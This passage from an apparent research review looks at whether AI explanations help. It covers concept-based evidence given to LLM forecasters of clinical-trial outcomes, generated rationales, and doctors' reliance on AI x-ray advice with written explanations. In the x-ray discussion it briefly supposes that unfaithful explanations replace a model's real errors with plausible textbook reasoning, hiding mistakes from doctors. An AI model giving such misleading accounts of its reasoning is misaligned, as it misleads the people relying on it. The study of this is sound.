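Language models made better forecasts when Shen gave them System A's concepts as evidence. Each line of evidence names a concept found in the protocol and describes how past trials with that concept ended. According to one line for the rectal-cancer trial, trials requiring "histological or cytological confirmation of cancer" ended in termination clearly more often. The evidence can also include a summary of how similar trials ended, which System A's explanation lacks. It reports each concept's own association with the outcome instead of the concept's weight in System A's sum.

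The table gives balanced accuracy for deepseek-v4-flash on 250 protocols per question. For the last column, Shen reversed the evidence, so that concepts associated with termination appeared to favour completion.

| Question | No evidence | With evidence | Reversed evidence, change from no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the trial stop early? | 61.0 | 71.2 | −18.2 |
| Will there be serious adverse events? | 66.4 | 77.5 | −11.8 |
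| Will it last longer than the median? | 66.0 | 75.6 | −27.5 |
| Will it enrol more people than the median? | 57.2 | 67.6 | −9.9 |
| Will any participants drop out? | 52.8 | 64.9 | −3.4 |

Correct evidence raised accuracy by 9.6 to 12.0 points. These gains are slightly inflated because Shen chose the best way of presenting the evidence for each question on the same protocols used to measure the gains. With one method for all five questions, the average gain was 9.1 points. Reversed evidence significantly lowered accuracy on every question except dropout, where the loss could be due to chance.

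The concepts' names and descriptions did little by themselves. When deepseek-v4-flash received them without the concepts' past associations, its average accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The useful part was the record of 6,000 past trials, and the names were a way to present it. When the model received only System A's forecast and its probability, it scored 65.7 on early stopping, well below the 71.2 it scored with the evidence.

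The losses from reversed evidence suggest that deepseek-v4-flash largely relied on the evidence it was given. That isn't unreasonable, because a protocol can show that a concept is present but not how other trials ended. GPT-5.6-terra was more selective, changing its answer on 18% of protocols when it revised its draft, compared with 41% for deepseek-v4-flash. In GPT-5.6-terra's best setting, correct evidence raised its score on early stopping from 62.9 to 70.8, and reversed evidence lowered it to 59.8, a drop that could be due to chance.

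After reading the evidence, deepseek-v4-flash changed its answer on the rectal-cancer trial from "complete" to "terminate", and the only explanation of the new answer is again text the model generated. The experiment with reversed evidence establishes that evidence influences forecasts in general. To find out whether the evidence changed a particular forecast, someone would have to run the model on that trial's protocol several times with the evidence and several times without it.

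Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) studied generated reasons used in the same way in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*. They trained one GPT-2 model only to write reasons and another both to write reasons and to judge answers. Three of the researchers then rated a sample of the reasons, and a BERT classifier used reasons from each model to answer five-option commonsense questions.

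| Source of the reasons | Rated as valid reasoning | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34% |
| Model trained only to write reasons | 29% | 46% |
| Model trained on both tasks | 11% | 47% |
| People | 49% | 95% |

The raters found valid reasoning almost three times as often in one model's output as in the other's, but the two outputs were equally useful to classifiers trained on generated reasons. A classifier trained on human-written reasons did worse with generated ones (23–25%) than a classifier with no reasons, apparently because it had learned to rely on any reason it was given. On the sentence pairs of e-SNLI, generated reasons lowered accuracy even after the classifier was trained on them. A good rating from people is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a model that receives it as input, and only a test with human readers can show whether it helps them.

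### What people do with explanations

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to examine 80 chest x-rays each, with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. For each x-ray, the system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participants judged whether it was present. Each participant saw 20 x-rays with the advice alone, 20 with a written explanation as well, 20 with a heat map of the image regions that influenced the advice, and 20 with both the explanation and the heat map.

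Across all the x-rays, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four arrangements. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with a written explanation alone than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They agreed with the system 67.3% of the time when it gave only a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other arrangements.

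Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. Participants were most likely to accept wrong advice when the text beside it was clinically sound, 10.1 points more likely than when they saw no explanation. When right advice came with sound explanations and wrong advice came with poor ones, text and a heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone, but text by itself didn't help even then.

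Participants' preferences were a poor indicator of which explanations helped them. They ranked the written explanations highest and the heat maps lowest. They also judged the system with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both gave advice from the same classifier.

The radiologists' ratings measured clinical correctness, not faithfulness. A faithful account of a mistaken diagnosis might well contain clinical errors that could help a doctor reject the diagnosis. An unfaithful account could replace those errors with textbook reasoning and make the mistake harder to spot. This would explain the harm from sound text beside wrong advice, but the experiment can't confirm it because it didn't measure faithfulness.

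Written explanations don't always increase reliance on wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the paper, this doesn't mean explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. People seem to have become somewhat more willing to agree, which mostly helped in this case.

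Easy access to the evidence may matter more than the explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 crowdworkers each assess an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. Some saw reasons for the verdict, some saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, and some saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could click to open the two documents the verdict was based on, and then chose either to use the verdict or to call for more research.

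Participants in every group named the documents as their most useful source. Those who saw written explanations used the documents less, but turned to them when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which appears to report the same experiment, found no significant difference between the groups in how often people accepted wrong verdicts. The researchers had designed explanations of uncertainty to reduce this mistake, but these explanations didn't measurably reduce it, and some participants found them contradictory.

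Kayser and colleagues' heat maps are input attributions and don't name anything, so the results don't carry over to System A's list of concepts. Studies of concept bottlenecks are more comparable. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) asked experts to diagnose skin conditions and other people to play blackjack, both with advice from a model. Some participants could adjust the model's concepts with sliders, which immediately updated its recommendation.

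*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reviews this kind of research. It finds some evidence that adjusting concepts helps people and models do better together, particularly when the model is not very accurate. But neither the blackjack experiment nor the dermatology experiment had a group that worked without AI support. The dermatology experiment also had no group that saw only the model's diagnosis, and none that saw the concepts but couldn't change them. Any benefit could therefore have come from the advice, the concepts or the ability to change them.

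None of these experiments compares a list of named features with a generated rationale. To compare them for Systems A and B, researchers could select protocols on which both systems make the same forecast, including some where both are wrong. One group of trial planners would work unaided, a second would see only the forecast, a third would see the forecast with the concept list, and a fourth would see the forecast with the rationale. Because the last three groups would see the same forecasts, any difference in how often they rejected wrong forecasts would come from the explanations.
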